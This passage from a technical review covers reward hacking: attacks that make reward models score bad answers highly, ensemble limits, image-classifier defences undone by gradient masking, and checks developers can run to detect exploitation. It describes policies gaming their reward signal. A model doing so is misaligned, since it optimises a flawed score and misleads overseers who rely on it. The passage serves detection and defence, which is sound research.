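| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 13% | 24% |
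| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The 27B model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. These faults are easy to see, so the attacks are not evidence of imperceptible features. The last column is consistent with the earlier finding that ordinary training leads to milder exploits than a search designed to find failures.

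Bukharin and colleagues tested the repair on reward models with 8 billion weights, not on these three models. They added about 1,000 training pairs in which an ordinary answer was preferred to an adversarial one, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. When a large reward model judged the policies, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality began to decline later. The process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers were too alike.

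REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) describe in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searches for good answers that a reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high, without using a second reward model. To find the good answers, REFORM has a well-behaved policy write one token at a time, considering only the policy's most probable tokens at each step and favouring those that lower the score. To find the bad answers, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the score. It runs both searches on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggests these have the most influence on training.

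The new examples made the training set about 10% larger. The researchers then altered test answers by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, or capitalising or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, but not when harmful words were capitalised. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had only 512 test pairs, so drops this small could be due to chance. Policies trained with the new reward models wrote answers that were slightly less harmful and about as readable.

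Both methods label their new training pairs automatically. If rewriting an answer makes its label wrong, the reward model learns to ignore a change that matters. Image classifiers trained to resist small changes have developed this over-smoothing error. Neither paper tested whether its reward models still detected a single wrong sign in a calculation.

### What an ensemble cannot detect

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores developers combine, usually by averaging. Suppose each member's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts:

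score = true reward + error shared by all members + member's own error

If true reward, the error all ensemble members share, and each member's own error all have a variance of 1, then true reward makes up a third of the gain in score from picking a single model's high-scoring outputs. Averaging five members cuts the variance of their own errors to 0.2, which raises that share to 1/2.2, or 45%. Adding more members can't raise it above 50%, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

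Some developers also subtract a penalty when the members disagree. This doesn't help with shared errors either. If every member adds 2 points for a long answer, the differences between their scores stay the same. Such an error is dangerous because it favours some answers over others. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that a shared error is harmless if it raises all answers to a prompt equally, since their ranking doesn't change.

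Frequency bias gives a reason to expect reward models to make similar errors. Models trained by gradient descent on the same comparisons are exposed to the same strong features and accidental correlations, and should tend to learn them in a similar order. Changing the random seed alters little of this. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

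A more recent experiment had the same outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judged a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's. The language model's accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

Disagreement between reward models is still useful for recognising extreme outputs. Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement between two reward models correlated with answer quality, as judged by a larger model. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for adversarial ones. A penalty for disagreement therefore adds mostly noise early in training and becomes informative once the policy has moved far from normal text.

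The attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. This was partly because the search favored answers that a second model scored low, so the result is limited evidence that large reward models share few errors.

### Looking at several resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence that keeps fine detail but makes it harder for that detail alone to determine the classification. The classifier receives each CIFAR image as a stack of four copies, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy also gets random noise, a small shift, and slight changes of contrast and colour.

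The second part of the defence is an ensemble within a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still mostly recognise a dog. They trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the results with a rule called CrossMax. After rescaling the scores, this rule takes a high-ranking score for each class, such as the third highest, instead of the average, so one fooled layer can't decide the outcome. They reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, without adversarial training.

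Fort has described adversarial attacks as a "baby version" of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. People can't write down how they recognise a dog, so they train a network on labelled examples. The network's labels then match theirs on ordinary tests, but an active search finds inputs where the labels differ sharply. A reward model learns human preferences in much the same way and can fail in the same way. The comparison has limits, since anyone can check a picture's label at a glance, while judging a long technical answer may take an expert.

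The defence was much weaker than reported. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the official code and reduced its accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The random changes and CrossMax had made the loss so jagged that the gradient was a poor guide to the nearest successful attack, so the standard attacks in the original tests got stuck. This problem is called gradient masking. To get around it, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, created attack images using gradients averaged over many random draws, and then used those images against the full defence.

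A bug in their first evaluation let the changes grow to as much as 20 times the permitted size, as Fort (2025) documents in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model. He also reports that some successful attacks misled people. When a lecture audience had to choose from a few classes, most people labeled an altered picture of a house as a road, as the model had. In such cases the small change may have altered what the picture seems to show.

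Attacks on the defence often produced changes a person could interpret, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat", which seemed to be a strength. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robust models have this property, but that a model can have it without being robust. A reward model whose gradients produce attractive, natural-looking pictures could therefore still have serious weaknesses on similar inputs.

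### Training a network on a child's view of the world

Another approach tries to make networks see more as people do. In *Getting into Shape*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on a "developmental visual diet" of images that start out blurred, faint and nearly colourless, as a newborn would see them, and gradually sharpen until they match the vision of a 25-year-old. All tests used normal images. One version raised shape bias (classifying by outline instead of texture) from 45% to 81% and lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Other versions raised shape bias to about 90%.

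A longer paper, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), includes tests against gradient attacks. At the highest attack strength tested, accuracy was 39% with the diet and 11% without it. The diet took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks did well against gradient attacks but worse against random noise. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026) presented the work at a vision science meeting in May.

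Reducing contrast was the most important part of the diet. In the longer paper, shape bias was 34% with ordinary training, 41% with blur alone and 73% with reduced contrast alone. The contrast step calculates the strength of every wave in an image and deletes those below a threshold, whatever their spatial frequency. Most of the deleted waves are high-frequency, because those waves are faint in photographs, but the step also deletes faint coarse patterns and keeps strong edges. This fits the earlier conclusion that a pattern's strength in the data affects what a network learns more than the pattern's spatial frequency does.

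The diet adds no randomness when the network is in use, so gradient masking is less likely than in the multi-resolution defence. But 39% still leaves most images open to attack. No one has yet reported using the diet for a reward model, where blurring or fading pictures could also change which picture people prefer.

Resembling human vision does not by itself make a network robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, compared 144 vision models on 105 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to brain recordings or human behaviour. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 9% of the variation in robustness, and average similarity to human behaviour at most 6%. Under the strongest attack, neither relationship was statistically significant.

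Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better, particularly those that measure a preference for shape over texture or a human-like response to texture. But with 105 benchmarks, a few would stand out by chance, and the sample included adversarially trained models, which may be robust for other reasons. The visual diet changed how models were trained and improved both shape bias and robustness. This supports a link between the two, although the diet could have improved each separately.

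### Checks a developer could run

Developers can look for exploitation without changing the reward model. The following checks cover different errors, and researchers have tried only some of them on policies trained against a reward.

| Check | What it can reveal | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the spectra of pictures before and after optimisation | Added grain or grid patterns | Detecting generated images |
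| Filter the pictures, or swap their fine detail, and rescore them | Whether fine detail produced the gain | Attacks on image classifiers |
| Reword answers and rescore them | Dependence on exact wording | Test sets for reward models |
| Insert a known fault and rescore the output | Over-smoothing errors | Facts in long answers |
| Score outputs with an independent judge | Errors peculiar to one reward model | Policies trained against a reward |

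To compare spectra, a developer would generate a few hundred pictures before training and a few hundred after, using the same prompts and starting noise, and average the strength of each frequency across each set. A rise at the highest frequencies would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove exploitation, since the pictures may have become sharper in a way that people like. An unchanged spectrum wouldn't rule out exploitation through coarser patterns.

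Rescoring shows whether the added detail affects the reward. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) combined the coarse part of an attacked image with the fine part of the original and measured a classifier's accuracy on the result. The same swap would work for a reward model. If restoring the original fine detail removes most of the gain in score, the added detail caused most of that gain.

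The swap makes sense only if the two pictures have nearly the same layout. Otherwise, a developer can blur both pictures and see how much of the gain remains. Blurring only the optimised picture would be misleading, because the blur may lower any picture's score.

An independent judge is the most widely used check. Kim and Sim saw a generator's HPSv2.1 score rise while other reward models' scores and the visible quality of its pictures fell. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* used two fine-tuned language models to judge how pictures looked and how well they matched their prompts. The best judge has a different architecture and pretraining from the reward model, so that the two share fewer errors.

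The attacks by Bukharin and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. People judged 83% of the attacks on the 70B reward model, which is built on Llama, to be successful. DeepSeek-R1, from another developer, rated 71% of them successful, but Llama 405B rated only 24% successful. For the two reward models not built on Llama, Llama 405B rated 99% and 82% of the attacks successful, close to the human figures. This is a single comparison, but it is consistent with models from the same family sharing weaknesses.

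A judge also loses its independence if developers use it to choose between training runs, because that is another form of best-of-n selection.
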